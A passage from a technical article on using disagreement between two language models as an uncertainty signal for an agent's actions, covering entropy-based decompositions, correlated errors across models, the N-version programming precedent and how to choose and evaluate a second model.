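where k and j both run over all n answers. The double sum compares each answer with itself, and those comparisons always give a similarity of 1. With two answers there are four pairs, of which two are self-pairs. If A splits evenly, its two answers match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value of 0.5.

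TU compares answers from different models, so it has no self-pairs and its average stays at 0.5. Subtracting an AU of 0.25 leaves an EU of 0.25, although the true value is 0. With n draws, the AU estimate averages (n − 1)/n times the true value, so ten draws would give an AU of 0.45 and an EU of 0.05 here. Leaving the self-pairs out of AU and dividing by n(n − 1) removes the bias.

The bias also affects the published EU results. Hamidieh and colleagues computed EU from two answers per model in their main comparisons, so those scores probably still contain about half of each model's own variation. The results for AU alone are unaffected, because scaling every AU score by the same factor doesn't change their order.

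### The same cases measured with entropy

Similarity isn't the only way to measure disagreement. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose Collaborative Entropy. It sorts the answers of all models into shared groups with the same meaning and works with each model's probability for each group. The aleatoric part is the models' average entropy over these groups. The epistemic part is the weighted average of each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled distribution p̄:

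KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ).

This divergence is 0 when a model's distribution equals the pooled one and increases as the two distributions differ more. With equal weights, the two parts add up to the entropy of the pooled distribution, so Collaborative Entropy is the classical ensemble formula applied to models from different developers.

| Behaviour of the two models | Average entropy | Divergence | Total |
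|---|---|---|---|
| A always refunds, B always checks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both refund half the time and check half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both always refund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A always refunds, B refunds half the time | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

All values are in bits. In the last row the pooled distribution is 75% refund and 25% check. A's divergence from it is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 and B's is 0.208, which average to 0.31.

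Unlike EU, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the models' distributions match. But it describes the pair of models rather than the acting model. The total is also 1 bit whether the models firmly disagree or are both undecided, whereas TU is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A score centred on A seems better for deciding whether to let A's refund go ahead. Sun and colleagues also weight the groups by the probability of each generated answer, which many commercial models don't return, though the researchers suggest counting answers instead.

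Sun and colleagues label the case where all models settle on one answer "We are very sure" and treat it as the ideal state. That label is too generous for an agent, since two models can both be confident in the same wrong decision, such as an incorrect refund.

Sun and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the combined score is better than the models' average semantic entropy. On 200 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.683, against 0.670 for average semantic entropy. They say that average semantic entropy and the aleatoric part are numerically equal, so the two should have the same AUROC, but they report 0.670 and 0.666 with two models, and 0.687 and 0.673 with three. These gaps are unexplained, and the larger one, 0.014, exceeds the combined score's lead of 0.013.

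Adding Mistral-7B as a third model raised the combined score's AUROC to 0.772. It also lowered the share of right answers from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the two-model and three-model results cover different sets of answers, and the third model may not account for all of the gain. With two models, keeping only the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty left 59.3% right under the combined score and 62.5% under semantic entropy.

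### What the experiments found

Hamidieh and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which five small models (versions of Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) each answered the first 100 prompts of ten tasks. To measure how similar the answers were, they turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. A larger Llama model judged which answers were right.

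AU and TU each used ten answers per prompt, and the table shows averages over the five models.

| Task | AUROC: AU | EU | TU | Accuracy when keeping 80%: AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 59.5% | 53.2% | 60.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
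| HotpotQA (combining several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| NQ-open (real search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 52.8% | 57.5% |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 39.5% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
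| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 26.5% | 22.0% | 27.3% |

TU was better than AU at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones on every task, with an AUROC up to 0.15 higher on HotpotQA. The practical gain was smaller. When the most uncertain fifth of answers was dropped, using TU instead of AU raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on HotpotQA and around 1 on most other tasks, but lowered it on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all tasks and models, the AUROC was 0.707 for AU and 0.746 for TU. The pooled result is relevant to an operator who has to use one threshold for many kinds of step.

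Some of the largest gains are based on very few errors. On CoQA and WMT16, each model answered 91 to 97 of the 100 prompts correctly, so every AUROC depends on how three to nine wrong answers ranked. The WMT16 row averages the paper's results for individual models. In a separate experiment on different ways of weighting AU and EU, the same paper reports WMT16 AUROCs of 0.32 for AU and 0.38 for TU, both worse than chance, and does not explain why they differ from the individual-model results.

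The average also obscures cases where the second opinions made the confidence signal worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC on that benchmark fell from 0.73 with AU to 0.63 with TU. If the acting model is more accurate than the others, much of their disagreement with it comes from their mistakes rather than its own.

Hamidieh and colleagues also compared TU with many other signals for Mistral-7B on eight of the tasks. TU had an average AUROC of 0.72, and the best alternative had 0.64. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, a form of self-report, scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

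The test on newer commercial models was much narrower. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, against 0.59 for AU. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so adding disagreement helped, but TU still separated right from wrong answers poorly. Later models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

#### Confident errors

The case for a second model is strongest when the acting model always gives the same answer. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the ten tasks and divided the answers into thirds by AU. In the third with the lowest AU, where models were most self-consistent, wrong answers had a higher EU than right ones. This was also true of the most self-consistent 5% of answers, which an operator relying on repeated sampling would trust most. The difference in EU was smaller in the other two thirds.

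The pattern held within each model and each task, so differences in task difficulty alone don't explain it. It contradicts the assumption behind earlier methods that low variation is a sign of reliability. Those methods consulted other models only when the acting model's answers varied.

More samples from the same model don't solve this. On TriviaQA, raising the number of answers from 5 to 20 moved Mistral's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76 and Gemma's from 0.70 to 0.71. One answer from each of the five models, five in total, gave 0.87 and 0.84. (The levels in this experiment don't match the main results. Llama's TU, for instance, is 0.87 here and 0.78 there on the same task with the same budget. The comparison within the experiment is more reliable than the absolute figures.)

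In a live comparison, if the acting model always proposes the same action for a given input, aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0 and epistemic uncertainty (EU) equals total uncertainty (TU), so disagreement between the two models' proposals measures EU directly.

#### EU alone is a poor reason to abstain

EU did worse than AU on most tasks, both in AUROC and in accuracy after dropping the most uncertain answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy on the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty was 61.8% using EU and 69.0% using AU. The parcel cases show that EU did worse because subtracting AU from TU removes the information that the acting model is undecided. When both models are guessing between a refund and a check, EU is 0 and the refund looks safe, but if only one of the two actions is right, the agent will be wrong half the time.

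An operator who wants a single score should therefore use TU. Hamidieh and colleagues also tried giving AU and EU unequal weights, and the best weighting for each task improved on the plain sum by at most 0.025.

#### A single second model

Most of these results come from five models, and there is less evidence for pairs. When Mistral-7B was tested with only one other model, TU still had a higher AUROC than AU on every task. On TriviaQA, this was true even when the second model was less than half Mistral's size, and larger second models helped more. Adding more models improved the result further on almost all tasks, usually the most when going from two models to three.

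These experiments used fresh answers to standalone questions and compared average similarities. A live check on an agent that samples one action from each of two models can compare only that pair. TU should still have an advantage there, but there is no reason to expect the same AUROC.

#### Tasks with many right answers

Disagreement signals an error only if the right answers resemble each other. For each task, Hamidieh and colleagues measured how often the models succeeded on the same questions. The more often they did, the better EU separated right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.72. EU worked less well where the models succeeded on different questions. XSum is the extreme case, because a news story has many valid summaries, and two good ones can differ as much as a good one and a bad one.

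Many agent steps have this problem too. The parcel agent can look up the order first or the carrier's record first. Two models that choose differently would get the maximum TU, even though the difference doesn't matter. Whether to refund at all is closer to a factual question with one right answer, so the evidence from question answering applies better to disagreements about that.

### Whether the labels fit

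Suppose the shop's rules allow a refund when a parcel is more than ten days late but don't specify whether weekends count. A parcel is eleven calendar days late. Model A counts every day and always refunds, while model B counts only working days and always checks the carrier's record. AU is 0 and EU is 1, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the choice of model. But the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous rule, which makes it aleatoric by definition. Adding the word "working" to the rule would resolve it, but replacing A with a more knowledgeable model wouldn't.

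The opposite error, in which missing knowledge looks like ambiguity, also happens. Suppose the carrier's record shows a status code that neither model knows, and each model refunds half the time. AU is 0.5 and EU is 0, which suggests ambiguity, although the code has one meaning that the models could look up. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model without the relevant knowledge may invent a different answer each time, which inflates AU. They also warn that EU can pick up differences in style, such as one model being more verbose.

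Other researchers reverse these labels. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) build on a method that uses a model to write several clarified versions of a question and then answers each one. For example, "Who has won the most World Series in baseball?" could be asking about a team or a player. They count differences between the answers to different versions as aleatoric uncertainty, and variation that remains once the meaning is fixed as epistemic. Hamidieh and colleagues would call that remaining variation aleatoric.

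Both approaches use an equation that splits total entropy into the average entropy with some factor held fixed and a remainder due to that factor. The factor is the choice of model in an ensemble and the interpretation of the question in Walha and colleagues' method. The two parts always add up to the total, but the equation doesn't determine what each part should be called.

The clarification method gives more sensible labels in both shop examples. Model A refunds when told to count calendar days and checks the record when told to count working days, so the method labels its uncertainty aleatoric, even though A always made the same choice under the original rule. With the unknown status code, no clarification of the customer's message makes A's choice steadier, so the method labels its uncertainty epistemic.

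But the answering model's knowledge can distort this method's results, a problem Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call epistemic leakage in *From Answers to Interpretations*. A model may give the same answer to every clarified version of a question because it knows only one answer, which hides real ambiguity. Or it may give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing, which makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. They tested this by keeping the clarified versions fixed and changing only the model that answers them, which should make no difference if the method measures ambiguity alone. On AmbigQA, the smaller Claude 4.5 model scored up to 4.2 AUROC points lower than the larger one at detecting ambiguous questions, though on a set of database requests it scored 3.1 points higher with one of the methods.

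They also found correlations of up to about 0.5 between the two supposedly separate parts, which they take as further evidence of leakage. This evidence is weaker, because obscure questions may also tend to be ambiguous, which would produce some correlation even without leakage.

Nahum and colleagues therefore propose measuring ambiguity without generating answers. A model lists possible readings of the request, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.63 at spotting ambiguous inputs, against 0.61 for the best answer-based method, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The advantage was largest, at about 5 points, on the database requests, where the output is a formal query and one reading can lead to many valid queries. This result is the most relevant to agents because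 tool calls resemble such queries in some ways. However, an AUROC of 0.63 is low, and the method fails whenever the model omits the reading that matters.

### Doubts about the distinction itself

Several researchers think the problem lies in the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself, rather than in any one estimator. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the related point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

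For an agent, whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge can change from one step to the next. If the agent can't access the carrier's record, whether the parcel arrived is a matter of chance to it. Once it has a tool that reads the record, the same uncertainty becomes missing knowledge that it can get with one call, even though the customer's message and the model are unchanged.

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) objects that the distinction merges two questions, where uncertainty comes from and whether anything can reduce it. People who label data for a language task often disagree. Clearer guidelines can reduce this disagreement, though researchers usually treat it as irreducible because it comes from the data. The uncertainty caused by the shop's vague refund rule also comes from the task, and someone can remove it in a minute.

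Even researchers who accept the distinction disagree about how to measure the epistemic part. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where only two candidate models remain and each gives the opposite answer with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain plausible, because only two are left. A third approach instead measures how far the input lies from well-covered training data. The two-model case is the same as the one where A always refunds and B always checks, so the EU of 1 in the table depends on the first definition.

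Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention and cite a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that the entropy version can understate disagreement when each model is undecided. For example, in a variation on the parcel case, A refunds 60% of the time and B 40%, and both check otherwise. The models favour opposite actions, yet the divergence between them is only 0.03 bits and A's EU is 0.04. TU is 0.52, so a live comparison would still find a disagreement in about half of attempts.

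These objections apply to the names and the causes they imply, not to the measurements of how often A repeats itself and how often B proposes the same action as A. TU is still a better warning of errors than AU. When A consistently proposes one action and B consistently proposes another, the disagreement is worth investigating, even though the numbers don't show whether the rule, model A or model B is at fault.

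The labels can still be used to ask what new information would end a particular disagreement. If clarified versions of the rule change A's action, the wording is the likely cause. If reading the carrier's record changes it, the agent lacked a fact. The answer matters for choosing between asking the customer, calling a tool and deferring to someone else. When both models confidently propose the same mistaken refund, there is no disagreement to examine. How often that happens depends on which two models the operator has paired.

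## Choosing the second model

The second model should succeed on the same steps as the acting model but make different mistakes. If it repeats the acting model's mistakes, it can't catch them, and if it fails on steps the acting model gets right, it will object to good actions. Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU worked best on tasks where the models got the same questions right. Pairs that make different mistakes are hard to find because language models have correlated errors, meaning that two models share errors more often than they would if their errors were independent.

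### A thousand steps with two models

Suppose the acting model and the second model each propose an action for the same 1,000 steps, and each is wrong on 200 of them. Each step has exactly one right action, so the models agree whenever both are right.

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on a fifth of the acting model's 200 errors, or 40 steps. If both choose at random from three wrong options on those steps, they pick the same wrong action one time in three. In the correlated case, both models are wrong on 120 steps and pick the same wrong action on 72 of them, or 60%.

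| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (agree) | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same action (agree) | 13.3 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different actions (disagree) | 26.7 | 48 |
| Only the acting model wrong (disagree) | 160 | 80 |
| Only the second model wrong (disagree) | 160 | 80 |
| Total steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps where the models agree | 653.3 | 792 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 98.0% | 90.9% |
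| Steps where the models disagree | 346.7 | 208 |
| Acting model's errors caught by disagreement | 186.7 of 200 (93.3%) | 128 of 200 (64.0%) |

The comparison misses only the errors where both models choose the same wrong action. If the acting model is wrong on a share p of steps, both models are wrong on a share b, and their wrong actions match with probability m, then

share of the acting model's errors caught = 1 − bm/p.

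In the correlated case this is 1 − (0.12 × 0.6)/0.2 = 0.64. The acting model is equally accurate in both cases, but the number of errors that pass the check rises from about 13 to 72.

The correlated pair misses more of the acting model's errors, because the two models more often make the same mistake and nobody inspects the decisions they agree on. An operator who looked only at the alarms would still prefer this pair, since it raises 208 alarms instead of 347 and the acting model is wrong in 62% of them instead of 54%.

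How many errors disagreement catches also depends on how many wrong actions are plausible. If the only choice is whether to refund, two models that are both wrong must agree. Disagreement then catches 80% of the acting model's errors in the independent case and only 40% in the correlated one. An order number has many possible wrong values, so two invented numbers will rarely match, although both models may copy the same typo from the customer's message.

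### The precedent in software

Engineers applied this kind of check to ordinary software decades ago through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. A railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems responded to disagreement by stopping, without determining which program was right.

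Engineers expected this method to be reliable because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by having students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

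Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The worst program failed on just under 1% of them, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them too. The experiment counted failures on the same input whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so comparing the two programs' outputs might still have caught some of these failures.

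Some shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of these angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had misdescribed their work. Their original conclusion covered one small program and was only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. They did not conclude that comparing programs is useless.

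### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the same assumption on language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

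The match rates in the thousand-step table are the HELM average and the rate expected by chance on HELM. The number of steps on which both models are wrong, 120, is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong and so doesn't show how often that happens.

Random choice is a low baseline, since almost any model is prone to picking certain wrong options. That matters for explaining why two models make the same error, but not for the agent's check, because a wrong action passes if both models choose it, whatever the reason.

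In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a university course repeatedly sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, taking 50 answers per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40 to 56%). This is strong evidence against trusting repeated sampling on hard questions, but the matching answers all came from the same model, so the result may not apply to agreement between two different models.

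Ding also ran a small check across developers, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 four-option GPQA questions. Models tend to favour some option letters, so Ding calculated the chance rate by shuffling the wrong answers while keeping each model's letter preferences.

| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
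| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48 to 63%). When it agreed with Haiku or Sonnet, the shared answer was therefore wrong 34 to 45% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for Opus. These rates are far above the 9% in the thousand-step table, mainly because GPT-4.1 gets about half of such questions wrong. The sample is tiny, and Ding warns that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as right.

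A larger test with newer models found a similar pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 305 four-option questions to answer from memory. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, two failing models would match less often, perhaps 77% of the time. Both figures are well above the 60% in the table.

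Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the match rate for agents, because test writers make the wrong options tempting. They can also hide shared failures. When Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked GPQA questions again without the options, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. Without options, though, models that are all wrong can give many different answers, and comparing those answers would catch such cases.

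### Another developer or the same one

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate which features of a model pair are associated with matching errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5.

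Models from different companies may share the same base model, because companies build products on each other's published models, as NVIDIA has done with Meta's Llama. In the most extreme case in Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

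More recent measurements use the error correlation, which is the correlation between two models' lists of answers when each wrong answer is coded as 1 and each right answer as 0. It is 0 for independent errors and 0.50 in the correlated half of the thousand-step table. Chen measured it for 15 models from nine developers, from cheap models to Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured it on the RewardBench test for models that judge which of two responses is better.

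| Measurement | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mix of four easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier judges | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |

If two models are each wrong on 20% of steps and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a fraction 0.04 + 0.16r of steps. Lowering r from 0.53 to 0.46, the largest difference in Chen, would cut shared failures from about 124 to 113 per 1,000 steps. If the two models still gave the same wrong answer in 60% of shared failures, disagreement would catch 66% of the acting model's errors instead of 63%.

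*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found no clear effect of model family. In the study, 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters estimated quantities whose exact values nobody can look up. Errors in single answers correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. The standard formula for the effective number of independent estimates is 2/(1 + r), where r is the correlation. It gives 1.05 for two answers from one model and 1.26 for one answer from each of two models. A second model therefore adds much more information than a second sample from the same model, but far less than an independent estimate would.

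Manrique and colleagues report that models' answers cluster by capability rather than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5's answers closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is weak evidence about whether models make the same errors, because they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Gemini answered 90.5% of questions correctly and Opus 86.9%, so they would both be correct, and therefore agree, on about 79% even if their errors were independent.

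Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for accuracy. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so more of their remaining "errors" are on questions with faulty answer keys. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that such faults explain little of the shared error in their data, but the models they tested were small and gave mostly wrong answers.

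Taken together, the measurements support choosing a second model from a different developer and with a different base model, if it is equally accurate and costs no more. The benefit is probably small when both are frontier models (the most capable available), and it doesn't justify accepting a noticeably less accurate model.

### Weaker, equal or stronger

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports a much lower error correlation, 0.07, between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, whose developer publishes the model's parameters. A weaker second model may make errors that are less correlated with the first model's, but it also makes more of them, and each one can stop a good action.

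The following example uses these correlations and invented error rates for the second models. The acting model is again wrong on 200 of 1,000 steps, and when both models are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time.

| Second model | Its errors | Error correlation | Both wrong | Acting model's errors caught | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 400 | 0.07 | 94 | 72% | 306 |
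| Equal | 200 | 0.50 | 120 | 64% | 80 |
| Stronger | 100 | 0.42 | 70 | 79% | 30 |

The stronger model catches more errors than the weaker one, even though its errors are far more correlated with the acting model's, and it stops about a tenth as many good actions. Correlation can do only limited harm because matching errors can never outnumber the second model's total errors. If the weaker model's wrong actions matched the acting model's only one time in three, it would catch 84% of the acting model's errors but still stop 306 good actions.

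Accuracy on the operator's own steps therefore matters as much as independence. How much it matters may depend on the task. Gorbett and Jana found that the size of the capability gap made no detectable difference to their signal on MMLU, but a stronger second model helped on trivia questions without answer options. The low correlation between frontier and open-weight judges may also not hold on other tasks. On a second test, of response safety, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage, and the Gemini judges' errors were about as correlated with each other (0.32) as the open-weight judges' errors were (0.29).

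### Why the stronger model shouldn't just act alone

If the second model is wrong on 100 steps and the acting model on 200, one could object that the second model should act instead. That change alone would halve the errors and require one call per step instead of two.

The objection is right that the more accurate model should act, but the choice matters only when the software has to resolve a disagreement. When the models agree, the same action goes ahead whichever one is the acting model. When they disagree, the action stops, and if the software then has to choose between the two proposals, the more accurate model's is the better default.

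The objection also applies to the common rule of following the stronger model whenever the two disagree. Under this rule, the agent takes the stronger model's action on every step, so it makes the same 100 errors as it would with that model alone, and the calls to the weaker model are wasted.

But the weaker model can be worth running as a check on the stronger one. In the example, the two models agree on 813 steps and are wrong on 42 of them. The agent stops for a check or a question on the other 187 steps, including 58 of the stronger model's 100 errors and 130 steps where it is right. Whether preventing 58 errors justifies 130 unnecessary stops depends on the cost of a false alarm. If every step were a refund decision at the earlier prices, the 187 checks would cost about 940 euros and prevent about 2,300 euros in wrong refunds.

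Published results on combining models support the objection only when the system has to pick an answer. In Manrique and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared thousands of mixtures of small models with the best group of identical models, and no mixture was significantly better.

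Chen explains this with a ceiling on accuracy. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a rule that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Real systems stayed well below this ceiling because the questions didn't indicate which model would be right. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose a model for each question, it chose the best overall model every time.

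Stopping is not bound by this ceiling, because the agent doesn't have to take either model's action. In the example with the stronger model, both models are wrong on 70 steps, so any rule that always picks one of their actions makes at least 70 errors. Stopping on disagreement leaves 42 errors, because the agent also stops when the models propose different wrong actions.

An operator also can't assume that the larger or more expensive model is stronger. Ding found that GPT-4.1's majority answers on GPQA were right 48% of the time, while those of the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini were right 52% of the time. In a simulation, sending uncertain questions to more expensive models gave 30 to 36% accuracy, while always using the mini model gave 40%. In Chen's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model on the easier mix, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best on MMLU-Pro.

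Cost can justify letting a weaker model act, but not if both models run on every step, because the operator then pays for the stronger model anyway. A cheap acting model makes more sense when the software calls the stronger one only before irreversible actions. The shop could let a small model look up orders and answer routine questions, and call the stronger model when the small one proposes a refund.

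### Different tools and evidence

Two models given the same faulty information can make the same mistake, even if they were trained differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that agents should be compared by their complete configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. They tested models without tools, so this part of their argument is still a proposal.

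One question in the Colombian law test asked about a specific government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and all 15 models got it wrong. A sixteenth model would probably not have helped, but including the resolution in the prompt might have.

Suppose a shop's carrier wrongly records a delivered parcel as lost. Both models read the record and propose a refund. If the second model could also see the driver's delivery photo, it might propose asking the customer instead. The disagreement would reveal a problem that no pair of models could find from the record alone.

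When both models receive the same context, a disagreement comes from differences between the models or from chance in their sampling. If the second model has extra evidence, a disagreement may only mean that the acting model lacked a fact. When the extra evidence is reliable and easy to get, it is better to give it to both models from the start, because this improves the action itself. Separate evidence makes more sense when each source is sometimes wrong and the operator doesn't want both models to rely on the same bad one.

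Smaller changes to the setup seem to help less. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed a group's error by about 1% at most. Giving each copy of a model a different prompt helped somewhat, but the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several changes. Letting the models discuss their answers was counterproductive, because three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers by 93% and left the shared error unchanged.

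### Measuring shared errors on one's own data

Published correlations vary too much between tasks to predict how a particular pair of models will do on a particular agent's steps. The operator can measure this by running both models on past steps with known correct actions and counting the five outcomes in the thousand-step table. The most useful result is the share of the acting model's errors on which the second model proposed the same wrong action, because disagreement would catch the rest.

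People or recorded outcomes, such as whether the carrier later confirmed the delivery, should determine which actions were right. A third language model is a risky substitute. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer, so the operator would miss errors they are trying to count. Automatic scoring also needs checking, since one of Chen's early scoring programs misread long answers and misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

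Errors are scarce in the labeled data, so estimates of the share the second model catches are imprecise. Suppose an operator labels 200 steps, the acting model is wrong on 40, and the second model makes the same mistake on 14 of those. Disagreement would catch an estimated 65% of the acting model's errors, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 78%. Even if the second model repeated none of the 40 errors, the true share of repeated errors could be as high as 7%. An operator with few recorded errors can label hard steps to find more, but the results will apply to hard steps rather than typical ones.

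For comparing several candidate pairs, Goel and colleagues offer a measure of similarity beyond chance, called CAPA. It starts from the observed agreement c_obs and subtracts the agreement c_exp that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Without those probabilities, c_obs is simply the share of steps on which the models choose the same action. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and k possible actions per step,

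c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Both models in the thousand-step table have an accuracy of 0.8, so with four possible actions, c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. The independent pair agrees on exactly that share of steps, so κ = 0. The correlated pair agrees on 0.792 of steps, so κ = 0.40. Tool calls have no fixed list of options, but this makes little difference here, since κ for the correlated pair rises only to 0.42 when k is very large.

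Agreement has to be corrected for accuracy because two accurate models often agree just by being right. Even so, the pair with the lowest κ isn't necessarily the best. In the example with weaker, equal and stronger second models, κ is 0.09 for the weaker model and 0.31 for the stronger one, but the stronger model catches more errors and stops far fewer good actions.

Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers. They count how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. In the correlated half of the thousand-step table, this is 72 of 280, or 26%. They then subtract the rate expected by chance, which they estimate for each question from how often other wrong models choose the same answer. An operator would need results from several more models to calculate this measure, which mainly helps explain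 why a pair fails together.

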